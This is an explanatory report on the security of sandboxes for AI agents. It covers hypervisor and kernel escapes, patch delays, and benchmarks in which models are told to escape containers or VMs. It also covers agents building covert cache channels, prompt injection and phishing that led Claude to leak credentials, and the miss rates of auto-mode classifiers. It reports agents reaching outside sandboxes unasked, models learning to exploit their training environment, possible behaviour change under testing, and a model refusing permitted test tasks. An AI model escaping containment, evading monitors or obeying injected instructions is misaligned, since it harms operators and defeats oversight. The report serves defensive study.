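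Two escapes involving Linux hosts became public within five weeks of each other that autumn. Paulos Yibelo found the first, PwnEscape, during a public challenge. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* reports that the cloud company Vercel offered $1 million in total for ways to escape its sandbox, which runs each customer's code in a container inside a Firecracker microVM. Vercel regards the microVM as the security boundary.

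iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* traces PwnEscape to an error in the host kernel's networking code, which has to process the packets a guest sends. A guest could alter part of a packet after the kernel had checked it, and Yibelo's team used this to take full control of the host. The attack needs no flaw in Firecracker or KVM, the two components that are supposed to contain a Firecracker guest, so not all of the 3,500 kernel flaws are a problem only for containers.

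The demonstration ran Firecracker as root and without its jailer, which is not how operators should run it. Amazon said the flaw did not affect its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services.

Vercel confirmed the flaw and paid Yibelo $50,000, the challenge's top reward. Google had paid $250,000 for an earlier KVM escape called Januscape, according to Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*. Yibelo says many talented hackers do not bother to report what they find, which is another reason to distrust low counts of reported flaws.

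The other Linux escape used a flaw in KVM itself. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory on AMD* (2026) reports that Oren Yomtov of Terra Security read about 127 GB of a host's memory from inside a virtual machine rented from the cloud company DigitalOcean. On a shared server, that memory can include data from other customers' machines. In a separate test on the researchers' own server, the virtual machine also changed the host kernel's memory.

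The flaw affects only AMD hosts with nested virtualization, which lets a virtual machine run other virtual machines inside it. KVM kept using a reference to memory that the kernel had already released, and the guest could fill that memory with its own content. The mistake came from a 2022 security fix that corrected one part of the code and missed another.

Yomtov needed root access inside the virtual machine. Getting it is an obstacle in many attacks on servers, but several sandboxes for agents give the agent root access by design. The nested virtualization is less common, though Andronchik and Lokhmakov found it enabled in arrakis's default image.

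The Hacker News found no reports of attackers using the KVM flaw. It adds that no guidance exists for detecting past attempts, so a successful attack could have gone unnoticed.

### Patch delay

Operators remain exposed to a flaw until they install the fix. The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor almost always release a fix on the day they announce a flaw, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found much longer delays in the products built on that software.

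In May 2026, arrakis still installed a version of Cloud Hypervisor that it had adopted 471 days earlier, and had missed 12 releases, including fixes for the potential escape and the host leak. E2B's package for customers who run their own servers had kept the same Firecracker version for 399 days, although a fix for the potential escape had been available for at least 44 of them. E2B does not publish which version its own cloud uses. Daytona was up to date because its standard installation takes runc from a current copy of Docker. A buyer who chose arrakis over Daytona at that point for its stronger design would have received a boundary with publicly known vulnerabilities.

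gVisor's developers work in the opposite order. They fixed four recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before the flaws appeared in the catalogue. Users who update routinely had the fixes long before anyone announced the problem. A company that updates only after a CVE announcement would have run vulnerable software for up to 15 months without a warning.

Fixes also take time to get from the kernel's developers to Linux distributions. The KVM fix was available from 17 November 2026, a day before Terra Security published its analysis. By 25 November, Debian 13 included it, but Debian 12 and four Ubuntu releases did not, according to TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288*. DigitalOcean had patched its own servers without waiting. Xen's advisory has no patch for versions 4.6 to 4.16, so some operators will not get one.

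Severity scores are an unreliable guide to which updates are urgent. The kernel's CVE team gave the KVM flaw 8.8 out of 10. Red Hat first gave it 5.6 and treated it as a way to crash a host, although Yomtov had already used it to read a host's memory. Within days, TecAdmin listed Red Hat's score as 7.8.

### Side channels between virtual machines

Data can leak between virtual machines on the same processor even if the hypervisor has no flaw. Spectre and Meltdown, which became public in January 2018, exploit the way processors run some instructions early, before it is clear they are needed. The discarded work leaves traces in the processor's fast memory, and an attacker can measure those traces to infer data belonging to another virtual machine or the host. Researchers found a related family of attacks, Microarchitectural Data Sampling, in 2019.

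Sandboxes for agents have the same problem. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of attack against Firecracker, and another group trained a neural network to recognise activity inside Docker, gVisor, Firecracker and AMD's confidential virtual machines from changes in the processor's speed. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite both studies but leave side channels out of their counts because they assume an operator who runs a single customer's code on its own hardware. The omission is reasonable for that case, but it makes their figures less useful to a cloud provider.

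In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack in which a guest reads the memory of the QEMU process that runs it on the host. It works on AMD's Zen processors and some older Intel ones. On one Zen generation it leaked about 32 bytes per second, so an attacker who has located a 256-bit key can copy it in about a second. Linux developers changed the kernel to clear the processor's stored predictions before control passes from the guest to QEMU.

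### Flaws in coding tools

Attackers often don't need a kernel flaw, because the tools built around the model have their own weaknesses. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports about what Claude Code does when it opens a project. Claude Code asks whether the developer trusts the folder, but the vulnerable versions read the project's settings before asking, and those settings could contain a command to run at start-up. If a developer downloaded a stranger's project to review a proposed change, the attacker's command could run before the developer had answered.

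Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it ignores a project's settings until the user accepts the folder. Rashidi confirmed that the US national vulnerability database lists two flaws of this type. One, rated 8.8 for severity, let a project run code, and the other, rated 7.5, could send the user's Anthropic API key to an attacker. The model does not decide whether a start-up command runs, so better training could not have stopped the command from running.

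Other coding tools have had similar problems. *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a flaw in the coding editor Cursor, which checked commands against an approved list. An attacker could change the environment settings that commands inherit so that an approved command did something harmful. A prompt injection could lead to code execution in Google's Gemini CLI until Google fixed the flaw in July 2025. Rashidi also describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio that let attackers insert commands.

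Lists of forbidden commands also often fail. In one study that Rashidi reviews, researchers collected 1,709 such lists from GitHub and had a language model propose ways around them. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the kind of bypass.

Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest that pays for working attacks on current software, gave coding agents their own category. An attack had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use of the agent. Persuading the model to say something forbidden did not count, nor did attacking modes without permission checks. Contestants demonstrated flaws in all three targets: Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. One Codex flaw earned $40,000. Several attempts against Claude Code and Codex used flaws that the vendor already knew about. This overlap is mildly encouraging because it suggests that easily found flaws are limited in number.

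### Flaws in vaults

A flaw in a secrets vault can expose many keys at once. In August 2025, the security company Cyata disclosed nine flaws in HashiCorp Vault and five in CyberArk's Conjur, both widely used. An attacker could combine several of the Conjur flaws to take control of the server without a valid login. Some of the HashiCorp flaws let attackers bypass login checks, and another let an attacker who already had high privileges run code on the server. Most of the errors were in the logic that decides who a caller is and what that caller may do, and safer programming languages do not prevent such errors. Both vendors released fixes before Cyata published its findings. Cyata sells identity controls for AI agents, so it benefits from such findings, but the vendors confirmed the flaws.

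### Audits of sandbox products

Buyers can also consult comparisons of whole products, most of them written by vendors. In February 2026, Cohen and Fogel of Pillar Security, which sells security software for AI, reviewed 14 sandboxes. They sorted them into containers, gVisor-style kernels, microVMs and operating-system sandboxes, and compared features such as network controls and session limits. They concluded that each type can fail and that what the operator puts inside often matters more than the type. In their example, a microVM with cloud credentials inside is hardly safer than a container with the same credentials.

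The paper's conclusion is sound, but its table on coding agents has errors. It lists no reported vulnerabilities for Claude Code, although Anthropic had received the start-up reports by then. It also lists Claude Code's sandbox as limiting reads to the current folder, but commands can read the whole computer by default.

TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* (September 2026) reports a test of four sandboxes, none of which blocked every attack. TNG planted fake API keys inside a project and fake secrets outside it, then told agents running Claude models to try six kinds of attack, including reading the keys, writing outside the project and sending data out.

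In TNG's test of four products, Claude Code's sandbox blocked writes outside the project but not reads, and the agent sent the file of keys to an outside server. The sandbox should start with no approved destinations, but TNG had turned off permission prompts, so Claude Code may have rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. On Linux, nono could not protect an individual file inside an allowed folder. TNG's own container-based sandbox kept the keys from the agent and protected the host, but the agent could delete everything inside the container. OMAC, a wrapper, blocked the reads and writes that TNG lists. TNG also makes OMAC and chose the attacks, so an outside test would be stronger evidence.

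nono also appears in Amiet (2026), in *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents*, a comparison with Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell that Kudelski Security published in November 2026. Kudelski sells security services, including assessments of AI systems. nono applies its limits through the host's own kernel, and they last for the life of the process, with no option to lift them for one command, unlike those of Claude Code. Its makers have since added a feature that gives each tool call its own narrow permissions and a stand-in for the real key, according to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026).

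The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026, is the most systematic of these efforts. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. It rates the strength of each layer from 0 to 4, as TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* explains.

| Strength | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement |
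| 1 | The contained program can ignore the limit |
| 2 | Software enforces the limit, but an operator could change it |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and nothing can undo it once applied |
| 4 | The protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox |

georgebuilds' *agent sandbox taxonomy* first scored 18 products, including E2B, Modal, Codex and Claude Code, and has now scored 26 in total. The project includes a program for testing a sandbox directly, but nearly all the scores come from product documentation. They therefore describe the intended design. Documentation would not have revealed, for example, that Claude Code ran a project's settings too early.

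Even an accurate score would not reflect delays in patching. The scale gives a microVM 4, the top score, for separation from the host whether or not the operator has installed the latest fixes, so arrakis would have scored 4 while running a version with a known flaw that might allow an escape.

The Taxonomy counts data theft as addressed if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. Claude Cowork would probably have met that standard at launch, yet PromptArmor got documents out through an approved address.

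For buyers who combine products, the Taxonomy takes the highest score at each layer, which assumes that the products work together. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that operators could not add five of seven standard Linux protections to Daytona without changing its source code, largely because Daytona starts its containers in a mode that turns such protections off.

The chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, wrote the TechRadar article. It praises the scale but points out that the Taxonomy scores neither what happens after containment fails, such as automatic replacement of stolen keys, nor how quickly a warning reaches a person.

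### Mature and custom components

Anthropic says that established hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor held in its products while its own network filter failed, and much of this evidence fits that claim. The Claude Code and Cursor flaws were in new code written for agents, and attackers could exploit them with little more than a prepared project. Cloudburst and the KVM escape required specialists, and gVisor had no catalogued escape in the two years that Andronchik and Lokhmakov studied.

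The claim is too strong as a general rule. Xen had its flaw for 11 years, a security fix introduced KVM's flaw, and both vaults were established products. The package proxy that failed in the OpenAI intrusion of July 2026 was widely used commercial software. Anthropic's statement also covers only its own products, whose virtual machines run on Apple's and Microsoft's hypervisors rather than Xen or KVM.

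Mature components have an advantage over new ones because many people have already tried to break them, though mostly by hand or with older tools. Anthropic used Claude to find the Xen flaw, and Yibelo's team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its work on PwnEscape. As such AI-assisted searches take less money and effort, a long record of withstanding attacks becomes weaker evidence of security, and operators need to be able to replace a hypervisor or host kernel within days.

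## Experiments in which models were told to break out

Flaw catalogues include only the flaws that people looked for and reported. A more direct test is to put a model inside a sandbox, tell it to get out and record whether it succeeds. Researchers first did this with containers that had well-known flaws, and by autumn 2026 they were testing microVMs designed to resist attack.

### SandboxEscapeBench

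The first systematic test came from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) ran the model's commands in a container inside a virtual machine. The virtual machine's disk held a file with a short secret text, called the flag, which programs in the container should have been unable to read. The model succeeded if it submitted the exact flag. A model that escaped the container was still inside the virtual machine, which separated it from the computer running the test.

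In most tasks the model has root access inside the container. It also has a shell and an internet connection, but no search tool. The prompt presents the job as permitted work for an ethical hacking company and asks the model to escape, without naming the weakness to exploit. Nobody monitors the container for suspicious activity, so the model does not need to be stealthy.

Each of the 18 tasks contains a deliberate weakness in one of three layers of software.

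| Layer | Tasks | Planted weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration (Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines) | 4 | Excessive permissions, an exposed internal service, flaws in management tools |
| Container engine and runtime | 8 | Six configuration mistakes and two runc flaws, one of them Leaky Vessels |
| Host kernel | 6 | One configuration mistake and five kernel flaws |

An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to complete them, from under 10 minutes to as much as two hours. Two other experts checked the ratings. Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

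The best models did well on difficulties 1 and 2, which involve configuration mistakes such as giving a container control of the host's Docker. At difficulty 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 14 of 35 attempts (40%). No model solved anything at difficulty 4 or 5. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku succeeded in 18% of all attempts, compared with 49% for Opus.

Many attempts cost only about one dollar. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn that a model that fails at one budget may succeed at a larger one.

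### Saturation within two months

The benchmark soon became too easy for newer models. Within two months of publication, the team tested several of them with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026, solved every public task at least once. It failed in 14 attempts, so its success rate was about 84% if the team completed all 90.

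All 14 failures involved a crash, in which the model's own attack made the sandbox stop responding. Crashes also accounted for 47–65% of the failures of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5. The team counts a crash as a failure because, in real use, it would attract attention and end the agent's work. This rule is sensible for measuring escapes, but a crash would still harm the operator. If an agent crashes the kernel its container shares with others, all of those containers stop.

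The new budget was 40 times larger, so some of the improvement may not come from the models themselves. Still, the change took less than five months, from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, whereas scores on Cybench, an older set of hacking tasks, took about 18 months to rise from roughly 10% to 82%. The public tasks can no longer be used to tell which of the strongest models is better at escaping. AISI keeps a private set for its own evaluations.

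### What planted flaws can show

Marchand and colleagues used known flaws because they wanted a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. They could run a reference solution to confirm that each task was solvable, which is impossible with undiscovered flaws. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* gives security as another reason for limiting the public release to known classes of weakness.

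A perfect score therefore shows that a model can recognise and exploit documented mistakes, but not that it can escape from a fully patched, correctly configured container or find an unknown flaw. Some of the kernel flaws date from 2016 and 2017, and public accounts of them were probably in the models' training data. The benchmark also excludes attacks on hypervisors, side-channel attacks and attempts to persuade the operator.

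Abdollahi and colleagues, who designed Airlock, cite the benchmark as evidence that current isolation is insufficient. That conclusion is fair for containers with these weaknesses, which AISI considers common in developer tools and hastily built prototypes. The benchmark is weak evidence about gVisor or Firecracker, because it did not test them.

During development, models solved tasks in four unintended ways, using weaknesses the team had left by accident. Two relied on default login details for the virtual machine, and one model remembered that a publicly known login key existed and where to download it. The other two used a different known flaw in the same outdated kernel. The team closed all four routes. Operators make similar oversights, and they may have no record of the agent's work that would reveal them.

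In another experiment, the team told the models which weakness each task contained. Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks roughly doubled, while GPT-5's barely changed at larger budgets. So finding the weakness was a large part of the difficulty for Opus. An attacker who controls an agent through prompt injection could remove that difficulty by naming the weakness in the injected text.

Sellers of isolation software can also use the tasks to test their products. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* reports no escapes from the company's own product across the 18 scenarios. Edera tried 14 of them on a running system and judged the other four from the product's design, because those four need software that the product does not contain. Like the benchmark itself, the result covers only known attacks.

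Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient. They also cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises using a hypervisor as a minimum.

### The Trail of Bits test

In August 2026, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6-Cyber to test the virtual machine they would normally use to confine an agent. The virtual machine ran on the researcher's own Linux computer, with KVM as the hypervisor and QEMU simulating the hardware. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, the company trained this model to do better at developing exploits and at advanced security research. Trail of Bits had early access to it through a joint project with OpenAI.

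Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes an experiment in which a researcher told an agent to break out of a virtual machine and read a file. After each success, the researcher strengthened the host and let the agent try again.

| Target | Flaws the agent used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| QEMU/KVM on Debian 12, not fully updated | Januscape, a KVM flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier | Host froze |
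| The same, with all of Debian's kernel updates | Two flaws in a networking library, both fixed by its developers but not in Debian 12 | Escape |
| The same, with QEMU and the library rebuilt from the newest source code | Three zero-days, and one kernel flaw whose fix Debian lacked | Escape |
| Firecracker | Kernel flaws that Linux developers had already fixed | Host froze, no escape |

Trail of Bits counts three escapes from the ordinary virtual machine, but in the first, the host froze after about an hour, before the attack had succeeded. This attempt would count as a failure under SandboxEscapeBench's rule. The agent had written its own exploit for Januscape because no public one existed, and the researcher had no doubt that a revised version would have worked.

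The second escape used the library that gives a virtual machine its network connection. The researcher had not known what this library was or that the installed version had two flaws. One had a CVE number, but the library's developers had fixed the other as an ordinary bug, so someone who followed only security announcements would not have heard of it.

For the third attempt, the researcher also removed every QEMU feature the virtual machine did not need. The agent worked for about 12 hours, during which the researcher's main job was to restart the computer when the host froze. The agent first attacked a print server on the host, but a security policy there blocked it. It then tried to read the host's memory through flaws in the processor, but this was too unreliable. Finally, it studied the source code of the host kernel, QEMU and related libraries, and combined four flaws to escape. It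 also found another flaw in QEMU's display code, but could not use it because the virtual machine had no display.

### How much one machine can prove

The test had no repeated runs, so it gives no escape rate. It does show that an up-to-date Debian 12 host with QEMU and KVM will not contain every agent.

Several choices favoured the agent. It had an explicit order to escape, many hours to work, and the ability to download code and research papers. The researcher had also turned off the kernel's protections against processor side channels, though this matters less than it might seem because the agent tried a side-channel attack and abandoned it.

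A more serious weakness is that the harness ran on the host and connected to the virtual machine from there. The researcher chose this setup because escape attempts might crash the virtual machine and any agent running inside it. But an agent on the host may be able to look up the versions of the kernel and libraries that enforce the confinement, which a confined agent would have to infer. Trail of Bits acknowledges that this could have allowed cheating, but considered the risk acceptable because the researcher could check the final exploit.

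The arrangement is plausible, since local sessions of Claude Cowork also run the agent loop on the host and only the code in a virtual machine. But an operator who had to keep restarting a frozen server would probably ask why it freezes.

In a second example, the security firm Calif used a different model, Claude, in its work on a QEMU escape. From a single prompt, Claude built one essential part of the escape, a way to read memory outside the virtual machine. People chose the target and the starting flaw, so the case shows less independence than the Trail of Bits test.

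### Patching, smaller attack surfaces and the reply

Trail of Bits concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can no longer contain a model with strong hacking skills. The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed, introducing the results in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) with the words "It won't work". InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) presents the test as proof that virtual machines and operating systems need better maintenance.

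Critics of the broader conclusion argue that each escape relied on particular errors and would fail once maintainers fixed them. They add that maintainers can use the same models to find the next errors before anyone exploits them. Some errors were in code that few people need. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, the QEMU maintainer Paolo Bonzini said that one affected feature served only Windows XP and 2003 and should be retired. Critics also say that the networking library falls outside the part of QEMU that its developers harden against hostile guests.

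The results only partly support this objection. A current kernel would have stopped the first attack. In the second round, the researcher had installed the updates that Debian 12 offered, but they did not include the fixes. In the third round, three of the four flaws were unknown, so nobody could have patched them. The fourth was fixed in the newest kernel, which the researcher was not using. That kernel would have blocked this chain of exploits, although the agent might have found another.

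Virtual machines may eventually become much harder to escape, as the critics argue. But maintainers keep changing the code, and a security fix can itself introduce a flaw, as happened in KVM in 2022. Because an attacker needs only one complete route out, defenders have to find enough of the flaws to block every route. An operator choosing a sandbox today has to rely on the software in its current state.

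The two sides give similar practical advice. Trail of Bits recommends a system with fast updates, virtualization software with few features, narrow permissions, active monitoring, a time limit for each agent and a fresh environment for each use. The time limit helps against an attack that needs 12 hours.

*Coding Agents in KVM* (2026), published after the test, still recommends KVM and QEMU for coding agents. The agent can manage a complete operating system while the user keeps control of the host. The paper notes that a separate physical computer would remove the path from guest to host but would cost more than sharing one computer between projects. It would also still leave the network as a way out.

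### Later tests of microVMs

Trail of Bits called Firecracker a substantially harder target but thought the agent might have escaped with more time. Yibelo's team found a host-kernel flaw, PwnEscape, during Vercel's challenge and later used it to escape from Firecracker, though Firecracker was running without its jailer.

The team used GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model with less training in exploit development than the Cyber version. In July, OpenAI had reported that Sol could find flaws and parts of exploits but could not complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. PwnEscape is consistent with that finding because skilled people directed the work. The team spent less than $700 on the model, according to iTnews, so a model that cannot escape by itself can still make an escape much cheaper for skilled people.

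Techzine's *Vercel offers $1 million for hacking its AI sandbox* (2026) reports that the challenge offered researchers money for escaping to the host, entering another user's sandbox or getting around the network restrictions. Vercel said in the announcement that it included the last two because an agent does not have to cross a virtual machine's boundary if the designers have overlooked a single network path.

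OpenAI tested its microVM sandboxes on isolated copies of its research systems, and the results became public in October 2026. Teams of agents had three goals: to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate between sandboxes that should have been separate. Some tests assumed that an agent had already left its sandbox, avoided the monitors and taken control of the host. The agents ran on some of OpenAI's most capable models, including the unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber. They received the source code and notes on possible weaknesses, and used hundreds of billions of tokens.

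Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) describes successes at the third goal. Two agents in separate microVMs passed secrets to each other through the timing of a processor's shared memory cache, without a network connection or a shared file. The agents also found channels in shared storage, competition for processor time and a shared store of web certificates. The article does not report whether any agent reached the internet.

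These are covert channels of the kind Lampson described. In 2017, researchers had already demonstrated one between two Amazon virtual machines that was fast enough for a remote login session. The new finding in OpenAI's test is that agents can build such channels themselves, although in most cases OpenAI had pointed them to the channel or given them a protocol. Most of the channels were slow, but even a slow channel can leak a password. An attacker would also need a cooperating program on the same physical machine, which may be hard to arrange.

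### Tests without planted flaws

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has also attacked real systems in tests. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host. The model also went from an ordinary account to root on a hardened operating system. The browser result is relevant to many coding agents because they, like browsers, run in process sandboxes.

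OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated Astra's cyber capability Critical, the company's highest rating. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find new flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

The security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on current software and devices with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. The challenges cover many kinds of attack, so the score does not measure sandbox escape alone. In one case Astra took control of a browser component, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. With the sandbox on, an attacker would also have had to escape it.

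| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's experts reported success against a hardened browser and operating system. The two groups may define "hardened" differently, and experts led the OpenAI tests. Even so, OpenAI's results are a reason not to treat the failed attacks in Irregular's tests as a limit on what Astra can do.

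None of these experiments included a reported attempt to escape from gVisor, so the evidence on its security still comes from its design and its record of flaws. Abdollahi and colleagues point to earlier research on weaknesses in its network code. OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj argued in a talk that microVMs are clearly better for agents than containers or gVisor, according to The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack*. Anthropic's deployment guide rates gVisor and virtual machines equally. Testing the same model against both, with the same budget, would help settle which contains agents better.

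### Ability and inclination

In all these experiments, someone asked the model to attack a boundary. The experiments therefore measure ability, not inclination, which is how often a model would try to escape without being asked. The risk from a hostile user depends mostly on ability because the user gives the instruction, though the model may refuse. The risk that an agent leaves its sandbox during ordinary work depends on both ability and inclination.

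A model's willingness can affect its score even on a test of ability. In SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts, while the older GPT-5 succeeded in 50%. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have made the newer model a weaker agent, but unwillingness may also explain the gap. In the transcripts, GPT-5.2 refused 4 of the 18 tasks in its first reply, and about 46% of its attempts contained language typical of a refusal. In 92% of its failures, it stopped using its tools before the budget ran out, which Claude Opus 4.5 never did. GPT-5.2's score may therefore understate what it could do with a more persuasive prompt or different training.

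Researchers can measure a model's inclination to escape only if they don't tell it to escape. Anthropic's Siren test gave no such order, and recent Claude models still sometimes reached outside their sandboxes, though rarely when the instructions described the rules. A related test, RedCode, gave agents based on 19 models more than 4,000 risky programming tasks. According to Rashidi, the agents were more likely to refuse dangerous actions on the operating system than to reject code with subtle errors.

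A model can attack its sandbox without a hostile aim. Bhardwaj warned that a model might try to get root access because it is overzealous in trying to help. Training can also strengthen this behavior. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment during one of OpenAI's training runs.

A model that shows little inclination to break out in a test may behave differently on another task, or when it recognises that it is being tested, so the result is hard to rely on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. An operator who wants a boundary to hold therefore has to assume that the agent will attack it, and has to test the boundary against a model at least as capable as the agent. OpenAI now includes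 such tests, using its most capable models, in the safety cases it uses to decide whether its training and evaluations may go ahead.

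## Tests of harm through permitted access

An agent can do serious harm without attacking its sandbox if it can read private files and contact outside addresses. For example, instructions hidden in a file led Claude Cowork to upload a user's documents. In February 2026, an exercise inside Anthropic showed that harmful instructions can also come from the user.

### The phishing exercise

A researcher sent an Anthropic employee an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step was for Claude to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Anthropic reports that Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 repeats.

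All the repeats used the same prompt, so the 96% rate does not measure how often employees fall for such emails. It also does not measure how often other prompts would work, although an attacker needs only one working prompt.

Anthropic's model-level safeguards compare what an agent does with what the user wants. Here the user had unknowingly asked for the theft, so a filter had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

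The environment would have stopped the theft if an egress rule had blocked the upload or a file restriction had kept the credentials out of reach. Claude Code's sandbox provides only the egress rule by default. An employee who trusted the email might have approved a request to contact the new address, but a file restriction would have protected the credentials anyway.

When staff shared the working prompt on Slack, someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive string to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

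An attacker can also write to an agent directly. The security company Varonis ran four phishing simulations on an OpenClaw agent that handled email, with mixed results. Varonis' *OpenClaw agent leaked mock AWS keys and CRM data in phishing tests* describes the worst case, in which a casual email from "Dan" asked for a test system's login details. The agent forwarded cloud keys, database passwords and server access details to an outside Gmail account. Blocking Gmail would be impractical for many email agents, so the operator would need rules about who may receive what.

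### Human approval

The usual alternative to a hard limit is to ask the user before each risky action. Claude Code users approved about 93% of these requests in Anthropic's earlier figures, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless and users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

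Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous permission requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that its automatic alternative was better. Even so, human approval would have to be several times more effective in real work to be a dependable safeguard.

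The operating-system sandbox cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%, which would reduce 50 requests in a session to 8. Fewer requests should keep users more attentive, but even when the study's testers were most attentive, they approved about five of every six dangerous commands.

Some users avoid the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

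### Automatic reviewers

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission requests with a classifier, a model that decides whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and tends to block. It blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of overeager ones, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage uses more reasoning to review the blocked actions. With both stages, the system blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions but misses 17% of overeager ones.

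The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, of which the classifier missed about 9. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, if a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier might treat that as permission to overwrite the project's history.

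*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested this weakness with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up branches or cancelling jobs. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Of the 253 actions, 93 never reached the classifier, partly because Claude Code allows file edits inside a project without review. Among the actions that did reach it, the miss rate was still 70.3%. A Claude model labelled the actions, with human checks. Because the requests were chosen to be vague, these rates do not describe ordinary use, but they show that the measured miss rate depends heavily on which cases are tested.

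Anthropic has since improved the classifier. When the AI safety testing company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. In the study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic made auto mode the default for many customers in August 2026. Within two weeks, Rehberger reported an attack that worked about 80% of the time. Willison (2026) notes that in a few cases auto mode prevented the agent from stopping the harmful code.

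Phishing also remains a problem. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction came through the user's input. The classifier treats that input as evidence of what the user wants, so it should allow these calls if the user really wrote the instruction.

### Prompt injection and repeated attempts

Developers now publish success rates for prompt injection attacks, but they test in different ways, and only the last three rows of the table come from the same test. The table draws on The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), VentureBeat and Anthropic.

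| Model and setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Agent Red Teaming benchmark | About 0.1% | 5–6% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
| Muse Spark, same benchmark | – | 16.5% in 15 |
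| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | – | 20.0% in 15 |

The setting can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment but often failed when it operated a screen, where safeguards lowered the attack success rate over 200 attempts only to 57.1%. For Opus 4.8, which worked in a browser, safeguards cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat.

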